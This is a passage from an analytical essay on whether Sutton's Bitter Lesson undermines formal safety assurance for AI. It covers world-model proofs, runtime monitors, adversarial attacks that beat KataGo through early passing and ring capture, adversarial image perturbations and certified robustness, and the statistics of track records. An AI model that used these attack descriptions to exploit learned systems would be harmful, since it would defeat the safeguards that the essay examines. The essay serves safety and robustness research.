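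*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows both levels in a single experiment. An AI agent plays an unfamiliar video game, guesses the rules and writes them as short programs. It cannot continue exploring while any of these rules contradicts a move it has recorded. It then restates the rules in Lean and tries to prove what is possible in the game.

The researchers prepared two levels with minimum winning costs of 19 and 36, then set budgets of 18 and 35, so neither level could be won. The agent attempted each level in three separate runs. Lean accepted a proof of impossibility in all six runs, but in two of them the agent had overestimated the minimum cost, as 20 for the first level and 47 for the second, because its rules left out moves that the game allowed. In one of these runs, the agent had not discovered that a block collects fuel by growing onto it. In the other,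 it thought a shot had failed because of limited range, when the terrain was the cause.

Both levels were impossible on the budgets given, so the agent's verdicts were correct. But with a budget of 19, the first level would have been winnable, and the faulty rules would still have supported a valid proof that it was impossible.

The researchers then told the agent only that its minimum was too high. Within four more attempts at each level, it found the faulty rule by playing the game, corrected it and proved the right minimum. Pan and colleagues also planted false rules in a correct model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move that the model predicted wrongly. On the first level, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs. It succeeded in 29 when the researchers listed the rules that the proof relied on, and in 30 when they identified the false rule. A proof cannot verify its premises, but listing the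 ones it relies on can narrow down which to test.

This comes close to what Sutton asked for, because the agent wrote its own action models and tested them against experience. But the conditions were favourable. The games were deterministic, mistakes did no harm, and the hint came from researchers who had found the true minimum by searching the game exhaustively, which nobody can do for a supply chain.

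Outside a game, the nearest equivalent is a runtime monitor, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends as a further layer of protection. The monitor compares incoming observations with the world model and switches to a more cautious controller if they disagree. A rise of 6 degrees in one minute would prove the tank's model wrong without anyone having to inspect the model. The warning would come early enough if the tank was cold, but if it was already at 46°C, the monitor wouldn't detect the error until the tank had reached 52°C. Nor can any number of observations prove that the limit of 2 degrees is correct.

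Sutton's principle also conflicts with assurance in one respect, because he wanted the AI system to judge its own knowledge so that people wouldn't have to. An assurance case is for people who don't yet trust the system, so they can't accept its judgment of itself as evidence. They need an independent check. A proof checker provides one for the reasoning, and a separate monitor provides part of one for the model.

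In more recent remarks, Sutton accepts formal proof as a form of evaluation. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that discovery takes three steps: producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He thinks ordinary generative AI lacks the evaluation step. Evaluation can come from people or from a clear goal, and the article's examples of such goals include a checkmate, a formally valid proof and a high reward in a simulated environment. Each of these goals depends on something that defines success, such as the rules of chess, the statement of the theorem or the simulator.

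### Good approximations

Sutton considers it essential that search and learning can find "good approximations". A chess program can slightly misjudge a position and still win, but a robot that slightly misjudges a floor's friction can hit a wall. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) argues that the statistical foundation of large language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. It cites Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the "V-model" because its results are probabilistic rather than rigorous. The V-model is the usual sequence in which engineers refine requirements in stages and then check each stage of the finished system. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) adds that exactness becomes a safety concern as models grow more capable and societies let them act more independently.

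Yet safety engineers rely on approximations all the time, including the robot's interval model, which errs on the safe side. A critic can therefore keep the weaker premise that an approximation is good enough if its errors can't make an unsafe action look safe.

Pan and colleagues state such a condition exactly for their games. A proof that a level cannot be won in the model also holds in the game if the model reproduces every optimal winning sequence, step by step. The model may be wrong about the rest of the game. Both faulty models failed this condition because they left out moves that optimal wins depended on. A measure of average accuracy could have missed this, since a model can predict thousands of ordinary moves correctly and still omit one that an optimal win depends on.

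Statistical methods can still provide some kinds of guarantee. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rejects the choice between complete certainty and mere estimates, and a claim that a robot will stop in at least 999,999 cases out of a million is itself statistical. Some learning methods give guarantees of this kind. Conformal prediction, for instance, attaches a range to each forecast so that the ranges contain the truth with a stated frequency. But as Ghosh explains, the guarantee depends on new cases being like the ones used for calibration, so it is weakest when a system does something new. The objection in *Correctness, confidence, and context* is therefore too sweeping for claims about familiar conditions, but much stronger for claims about how a system will behave in conditions that nobody has sampled.

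### Three readings of the lesson

Much of the disagreement comes from different views of what the lesson covers. On the narrowest reading, it covers only performance. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* reads it this way, and denies that the lesson shows there is nothing to learn about how AI systems solve problems internally. TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) shares this reading but objects that Sutton's single goal leaves little or no room for safety, security or transparency.

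Sutton's evidence from 2019 supports only this narrow reading. His wording also favors it, because he warns against building knowledge into "agents", and an inspector's model of a tank is not part of the agent that controls the tank. But his notes from 2001 show that he had wider concerns. The separation between model and agent is also incomplete in practice. If a guard vetoes every action that it cannot approve using its world model, the model's limits restrict what the whole system can do.

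A much broader reading extends the lesson to everything AI researchers build, including formal languages. *Beyond Statistical Learning* considers systems in which a neural network translates a problem into a formal language and a separate program solves it exactly. It cites Sutton in warning that using a language designed by people may limit the whole system. Zac Hatfield-Dodds does not mention the lesson in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but he makes a related prediction that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

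Taken literally, the broad reading also covers cases where it is false. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build pocket calculators or operating systems. A language model may well write a calculator's code now, but the calculator still does exact arithmetic by fixed rules, and people want exact answers from it.

That example suggests a middle reading, in which the lesson applies to how an artifact is produced but not to what makes it acceptable. *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (Zhang, 2025) applies the lesson to proofs about programs, arguing that finding a proof is a search problem like chess or Go, so general methods should beat hand-written rules. The verifier's standard stays the same. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, adds that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the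 model can try again. Dalrymple's current plan, as The Cognitive Revolution describes it, has the same structure. An untrusted AI system would produce software and small neural networks with proofs attached, and nobody would deploy them until a verifier had checked the proofs.

Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, sees no conflict between the Bitter Lesson and the solvers used in verification in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*. These solvers decide whether a set of logical statements can all be true, and their core algorithms get their power from computation. He concedes that the rules of thumb guiding their searches may encode human habits of thought, but he expects more computation to find better rules.

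Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* takes the lesson to favour anything that scales well across many processors over hard-coded heuristics. A claim in a world model, such as "A minute of heating adds at most 2 degrees", differs from a heuristic because it is true or false whether or not it helps anyone. Deep Blue's partial credit for a blocked rook was a heuristic, and its only merit was that it helped to win.

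Ammann's version of the lesson is narrower than Sutton's. Sutton also warns against building in discoveries, which are presumably true, because doing so makes it harder to see how the process of discovery works. That matters a great deal when creating an intelligent agent but very little when certifying a chemical tank.

The production reading fits Sutton's arguments best, but it is easiest to apply where a standard of acceptance already exists. Zhang starts from a given specification, and even a simple one can be incomplete. In his example, the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list could be validly proved to meet the specification.

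No program can check a world model the way a proof checker checks a proof, because a world model is correct only if it matches the world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model from experience while also building a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The predictions would help keep the symbolic model accurate, but the guarantee would then depend on how well the two models match. Brooker describes a simpler combination that Amazon already sells, in which a language model extracts rules from a company's documents and a solver checks a chatbot's answers against them. If the language model misreads a refund policy, the solver will approve every answer that agrees with the mistake.

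## Average scores and worst-case behaviour

Go and computer vision are two of Sutton's four examples, and general methods won in both. Researchers have since looked for the worst mistakes the winning systems make. A guarantee has to cover the worst case, but the fact that contests reward average performance would hardly matter if the methods with the best average scores also had the best worst cases.

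### Go programs and trained adversaries

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Like AlphaZero, it learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it.

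The researchers could show KataGo's network any position and read its output, but had no access to its weights. They froze KataGo, had an adversary play against it, and trained the adversary only on the adversary's own moves. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary began with random play, so it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and then stronger ones as it started to win.

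One adversary needed 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute to win 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo was using. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule by hand that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the amended program, which was about as strong as the original.

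When the researchers repeated the training against the amended program, the new adversary found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary was trained with 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo, and human amateurs can beat it. Yet it won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Raising the search to 10 million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many, helped, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. A search of that size can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

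People can copy the attack. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs. Many enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaw before the team found it through search and learning.

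In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) thought Go should be one of the easier domains in which to build a robust system. Go programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the training already consists of games against an opponent trying to win. They tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had already started a small share of its training games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary. But a retrained one beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and, as the research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Beyond the Board*, in 27 per cent when it examined 65,536. The developer added positions from that attack too, but a new adversary won 56 per cent of its games against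 the May 2024 network at 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and the rule against repeating a position then blocks the recapture it needs. Human experts could reproduce several of these attacks, although the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one of the newer ones as difficult for people to learn.

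Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo network could beat every earlier adversary. But the last adversary, trained with about a quarter of the compute used to train that network, won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary, which had not trained against the intermediate networks, used less than 5 per cent of the final network's training compute. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

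Finally, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program played at roughly the level of the best humans, but it still lost 78 per cent of its games to a ring attack when searching 65,536 positions per move. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never reach the positions that would expose its error.

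*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) had more success with a network that mixes the two designs, which cut the ring adversary's win rate from 70 to 24 per cent. But this was a test against a known attack, and Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against any fixed attack is easy. The difficulty is withstanding new ones. KataGo itself moved to transformers between July and September 2026. Its announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones and do not mention ring attacks. Greater strength alone is weak evidence of a fix, because the defeated versions were already very strong.

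These experiments don't show that human knowledge would have done better overall. They didn't test any hand-built Go programs, and the ones in Sutton's history were far weaker players. But the hand-written rule about passing stopped every possible opponent from winning by one method, which no amount of training achieved for the ring attack. The rule worked only against that method, which its designers already knew about.

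More computation may still solve the problem. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so a method that found attacks with less compute would let developers train against many more. That solution would fit Sutton's argument well. But the developers would still know only that none of the adversaries they had trained could beat the program.

### What scale has bought in vision

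An attacker can often make a neural network mistake a dog for a truck by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Researchers therefore report three kinds of accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after attack programs have altered the images within a fixed limit. Certified accuracy is the share that the network has been proven to classify correctly under every alteration within that limit.

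*LiST* (2026) explains why a network's true robustness lies between the two stricter measures. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because attack programs may miss the most damaging alteration, and certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a proof method may fail on an image that is safe.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a network that correctly classified 94.78 per cent of unaltered images but none under attack. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and the attack could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

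To explain such failures, the researchers started from random noise, generated images that the network classified as cats with high confidence, and estimated how many independent directions these images varied in. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. The generated "cats" varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a single class varied in only 10 to 20. The images the network classifies as cats therefore fill almost the whole space of possible images, and the right small change turns nearly any photograph into one of them. CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of captioned images, had the same fault. The images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, and so did those it matched to a string of gibberish.

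The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack each training image before the network learns from it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured what scale adds to this method. They trained networks of different sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated images and fitted the results with a formula. For ideal training images, it is

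L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L measures a network's error on ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of adjustable parameters, and D is the number of training images. The other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains.

The formula helped Bartoldson and colleagues balance network size against data. They matched the previous record on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent less compute, then raised it from 71 to 74 per cent with a run of more than 10²¹ operations. Scale helped, but the fitted curve levels off near 90 per cent even with unlimited compute. They estimate that reaching human performance, also about 90 per cent, would take some 10³⁰ operations, which means thousands of years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The estimate extrapolates one training method far beyond the data, so a better method could overturn it. *Lipschitz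 Thinking*, a review published in October 2026, still gives 74 per cent as the record.

Part of the shortfall came from the test. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that had defeated the record network. From their answers, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. Without these images, the network's score rises to 79 per cent. The test assumed that a change of at most 8 steps never alters what a picture shows, which was false for about 7 per cent of the 10,000 test images. Training a larger network could not correct this assumption, because it was built into the scoring.

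Certification offers better evidence for the lesson. A technique called randomized smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, has a network classify every noisy copy, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves only slightly and mostly overlaps with the old one. The vote therefore cannot change much, and a class with a large enough lead must still win. *Position* (2025) gives the distance over which the result is certain to hold as

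r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 90 and 10 per cent, r is about 0.64. If they are 99 and 1 per cent, r rises to 1.16. The two bounds come from a random sample of noisy copies, so a certificate has a small probability of being wrong, which the user chooses in advance.

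In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) applied smoothing to two models that other people had trained for other purposes, without retraining either. A diffusion model, the kind that generates pictures, removed the noise, and a standard classifier labelled the result. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, they certified 71 per cent of images at a distance of 0.5. That was 14 percentage points better than any earlier method, including those using networks specially trained for noisy images.

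Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half its range, or every value by about a third of one step on a 0-to-255 scale. The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the distance grows.

| Certified distance | Equal change to every colour value (steps out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
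|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 60.0% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% |

The noise lowers accuracy from the 88.6 per cent that the classifier alone reaches on clean images. At a distance of 3, some specially trained systems did better than the ready-made pair.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that smoothing works on any classifier without modification. To rely on the certificate, people have to understand a short theorem and trust that the program drew its noise at random, but they don't have to understand the network.

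Other certificates avoid sampling by limiting how much a network's output can change when its input changes. A network has a Lipschitz constant of K if the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Suppose a positive output means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". If the output is 0.8 and K is 1, no input change smaller than 0.8 can switch the label from "cat" to "dog". Engineers bound K for a deep network by multiplying the constants of its layers. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of more than 3,300, which would reduce the guaranteed distance in this example from 0.8 to about 0.0002, so designers try to keep every layer's constant at 1.

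For years this worked only in small networks, mostly with no more than 32 million parameters, and the gains from making them larger soon tailed off. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks with one to two billion parameters and found that accuracy kept improving with size. Their networks certified up to 8 percentage points more of ImageNet than earlier Lipschitz networks at a distance of 1. They proved that a certain kind of convolution, a standard building block in vision, preserves distances exactly only if it does nothing but shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign, so they replaced convolutions with plain shifts. More data also helps such networks, but *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set improved certified accuracy by only about 5 per cent.

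Critics of hand-built models can claim much of this as support. Large general-purpose models produced better certificates than specialised models did, and certified networks have started to benefit from scale. But people still worked out what the certificates would contain and why anyone should believe them. This fits the view that the Bitter Lesson applies to how an artifact is produced, not to what makes it acceptable.

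The certificates are also quite narrow in scope. Certified accuracy is an average over test images. For a new photograph, a certificate guarantees that small changes will not alter the model's answer, but that answer may already be wrong. Fog or a change of viewpoint can easily move an image much further than the certified distance. *Position* argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

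### Which safety scores rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of language models' progress on safety tests is simply progress in general ability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, which draws on that study, reported that about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability.

The analysis starts with a table of many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table's first principal component is the weighted combination of tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, so a test that separates strong models from weak ones counts for more. This combination gives each model a single capability score. The last step is to calculate how closely the models' capability scores correlate with their scores on each safety benchmark.

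Truthfulness and agreement with human preferences rose with capability. So did scores on tests for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. More capable models also handled a fixed set of adversarial inputs better, but capability was relatively weakly related to resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. Tseng and colleagues had found the same difference in Go, where a retrained attack was harder to stop than a known one.

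*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that scale does not solve, because the rest will shrink as models improve. By this use of Sutton's argument, worst-case behaviour under attack is worth working on.

Readers of the post objected to the method. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a correlation may reflect the history of the field rather than an effect of capability. If developers began to remove dangerous knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation on weapons tests could turn positive. Someone could also influence the result by choosing which models to include. Another reader pointed out that a correlation doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If ten models scored from 50.1 to 51.0 in exact order of capability, the correlation would be perfect even though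 the total gain was less than one point.

The researchers largely agreed. They replied that correlations are a starting point for working out which problems will persist, and that it makes most sense to compare models trained with similar techniques. They had also found that truthfulness was less closely correlated with capability among weaker models than among stronger ones, and they thought sycophancy might follow the same pattern. Their figures come from open models available in 2024, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

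### Correct on average and correct on every input

*Beyond Statistical Learning* explains mathematically why a model with a good average score can still make a serious error. If ℓ(x) is the model's error on input x, statistical learning minimises the average of ℓ(x) over inputs from the same source as the training data. Exact learning requires the model to be right on every valid input, so it minimises the maximum of ℓ(x).

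Suppose a system has to learn a rule for comparing two 50-digit binary numbers. The rule is either "the left number is greater than the right" or "the left number is greater than or equal to the right". The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ random pairs. The paper proves that, for at least one of the two rules, any learner given fewer than about 560 trillion random examples has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify it. Faster computers do not help, because the examples will probably not include a pair that distinguishes the rules. A learner that settles on the wrong rule has an almost perfect average score, and random tests would probably miss its error too.

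Generality adds to the difficulty, because a learner with fewer built-in preferences must rule out more alternatives from data. Many learning methods are symmetric, meaning for example that they have no built-in preference between the labels 0 and 1. The paper shows that some standard neural networks would need hundreds of trillions of random examples to learn the "greater than or equal to" rule reliably, even though the rule is simple enough for a linear classifier. One type of linear classifier can learn any linear rule on 100 binary digits from at most 202 well-chosen examples. Somebody has to know the rule to choose those examples, so human knowledge here replaces an enormous amount of data.

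It is acceptable for a guard like the warehouse robot's to misjudge some safe stops, but it must recognize the rare unsafe ones, and random data may not contain any.

The paper considers the objection that current methods are working, and accepts that they may in time remove every mistake that matters in practice. Its experiment with logic puzzles gives some grounds for optimism. A model that had learned to write out each step of its reasoning solved every test puzzle from the generator that produced its training data. It also solved 99.9 per cent of the puzzles from a different generator, which is a very good score on unfamiliar puzzles but still short of exactness.

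A modern language model can also avoid comparing numbers itself by writing a one-line program, which is exact for the same reason a pocket calculator is. *Beyond Statistical Learning* makes a similar point about AlphaZero and AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It argues that poor learning can slow such systems down but cannot make them give a wrong answer. This is true of AlphaProof once a problem is in formal language, because a proof checker rejects every faulty proof, but it is not true of programs that play Go in AlphaZero's style. KataGo, for example, has an exact model of the game and never breaks the rules, but no program can search Go to the end, so nothing checks whether its chosen move loses.

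## How much trust a track record can justify

Players who study their games with KataGo still have good reason to trust most of its advice, because it has played far better than any of them for years. Someone could argue from this example that assurance is a kind of performance, and that a system deserves trust once it has worked reliably for long enough, whatever is inside it. If so, a black box could gain assurance simply by running, nobody would have to write a world model, and Sutton's general methods would be competing on performance, where they do best.

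### Reliable processes

Philosophers call this kind of view reliabilism. In Alvin Goldman's version, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine is no reason to expect another.

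In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this idea to computer simulations. They argue that scientists are justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, even though a simulation can involve too many steps for anyone to look at, let alone check. If justification required checking every step, scientists would have no grounds for believing most of what their computers calculate.

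They add a condition, though. Goldman's view allows people to rely on a method without having any reason to think it reliable, and Durán and Formanek want scientists to supply reasons. They list four sources:

- tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- agreement among models with different structures
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
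- expert judgement

A track record is therefore only one source of support among several, and they warn that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another. Each source also needs its own support, and they admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

According to Goldman, a regulator could be justified in believing that a plant is safe even with nothing to show anyone else. An assurance case has to give other people grounds for confidence, so it must also meet the extra condition.

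Medicine can establish that a treatment works, for example through randomised trials, before anyone knows how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of prescribing lithium they still had not settled how it steadies mood. Treatments based on convincing but false explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that it did not. If a neural network diagnoses a disease more accurately than a model that doctors can follow, insisting on the simpler model means missing more cases.

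This is a good argument for accepting opaque systems where trials can measure the errors that matter. Missed diagnoses are common enough for a trial to count them, but the failures that worry the regulator of an airline or chemical plant are so rare that a trial may never include one.

### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. It gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If a failure rate would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely, we can reject that rate with 95 per cent confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the highest rate that we cannot reject is

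p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The warehouse robot was supposed to stop in time in at least 999,999 cases out of a million, so it needs about 3 million stops without a failure. A robot that brakes once a minute, day and night, would take 5.7 years to complete them, but a hundred robots would take three weeks. A black box's record alone could support a claim of this size if its future stops resemble its past ones.

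Aviation regulators set a much harder target. They expect failures that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that rate with a track record would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a target ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

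They also considered whether programmers could get there sooner by fixing each bug as it appeared. They took six experimental programs, plotted how quickly the failure rate had fallen with each fix, and assumed that the trend would continue. If it did, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. They cite records from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

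Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer believes before the test and updates it. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. By this formula, an even chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion clean hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. The rule of three requires three times as much testing because it provides much more confidence.

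The same problem arises for cars, although the safety target is less extreme. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

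Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without a reported injury would support a similar claim about injuries. The safer a system is, or the rarer the harm, the longer it takes to demonstrate its safety by running it.

### Larger fleets and prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock chose the number of cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) quotes Derek Jones, who called the 400-year figure silly. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

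The same post quotes Strigini's reply. Kalra and Paddock asked how anyone could show that a car was safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers, whereas Jones's 100,000 cars are already on the roads. Aviation authorities can see in retrospect that most types of large airliner have had few accidents. They find it difficult to decide beforehand whether a new type will do as well or will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design. Evidence accumulates quickly with a large fleet because the fleet exposes many people to the risk under investigation.

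Even now, few operators have a long enough record to be useful. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, December 2025) reports that very few companies had driven enough miles for statistical testing, and that only one had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. It names Waymo, where Scanlon, Kusano and their colleagues all work, as the only company known to have released both crash and mileage data.

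Airliners are certified and have an excellent safety record, so regulators must be relying on something besides test hours. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, they rely on prior evidence. If careful design and analysis have made engineers 95 per cent confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, they need much less evidence from testing. After n hours without a failure, they can expect about 10n more failure-free hours.

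Engineers can also extend the claim in stages. A small fleet might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, and a claim about that year would need only 10,000 hours of testing, which ten copies could complete in six weeks. The first year's experience then supports a claim about the second year, when the fleet is larger, and so on.

This is the best answer to Butler and Finelli's calculations, but it helps little with a black box. The 95 per cent comes from engineers being able to state why the system works and justify each reason. Bloomfield and Rushby say that systems based on machine learning may not qualify for the tenfold extension because they are not suited to this kind of analysis. In staged deployment, first-year passengers also bear the risk that the engineers' initial confidence was misplaced.

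The record of the *method* that produced a system can also serve as prior evidence. If a way of training controllers has succeeded every time, the next controller will presumably be good as well, but a short record can't justify a claim that its chance of failure is one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts. With no prior opinion, that chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten attempts give 11/12, so the next attempt still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing.

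The same arithmetic applies to formal methods. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting evidence of how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Strigini says in 2025 slides titled *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the intensive and expensive analyses behind claims of very low accident rates are often wrong. A proof about a formal world model is therefore strong prior evidence only if people have good grounds for believing that particular model, and a general record of success with such models would not be enough.

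Engineers have also tried to reach extreme targets by combining systems with modest records. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand only once in 10 billion. But in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, programs written by separate teams failed together much more often than independence would predict, because different teams make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone. Shared mistakes also weaken the second source on Durán and Formanek's list, since models that agree may share an error.

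### When the conditions change

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose that the warehouse robot hits the wall whenever it brakes on oil, and that oil lies under one stop in 10 million. The robot then has about a 74 per cent chance of completing 3 million stops without a crash. If it did, its engineers would correctly claim a failure rate below one in a million, but that claim could become false if oil became more common.

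Now suppose the owners move the robot to a warehouse where a forklift leaks, so that oil lies under one stop in a thousand. The robot crashes a thousand times as often as the claim allows, although it hasn't changed. Nobody could have seen this risk in its record, which probably didn't include a single stop on oil. The interval model from the same warehouse would be wrong about oil too, but the range of friction that its guarantee depends on is at least explicit.

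Real fleets often change where they drive. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driverless service in San Francisco that began in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet drove more in crowded districts, and the benchmark crash rate for its mix of streets was over 30 per cent above the county average. Anyone who compared the two periods without adjusting for location could mistake the effect of the new streets for a change in the fleet's safety.

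People sometimes change the conditions behind a system's track record by acting on its output. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was correct, because hospitals usually send such patients straight to intensive care. But if a hospital used the rating to decide who needed intensive care, it would withhold from these patients the treatment that had made the rating correct.

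The systems also change. Chambers argues that altering one line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates every safety claim based on past operating hours. His example is the internet company Cloudflare, where a single faulty firewall rule caused a worldwide outage in July 2019. This is too strict as a general rule, since engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one part of a system. But they need to know how the parts interact to show this, and nobody knows that in enough detail for a large neural network. Retraining such a network may therefore reset its safety record to zero, even if its average score improves.

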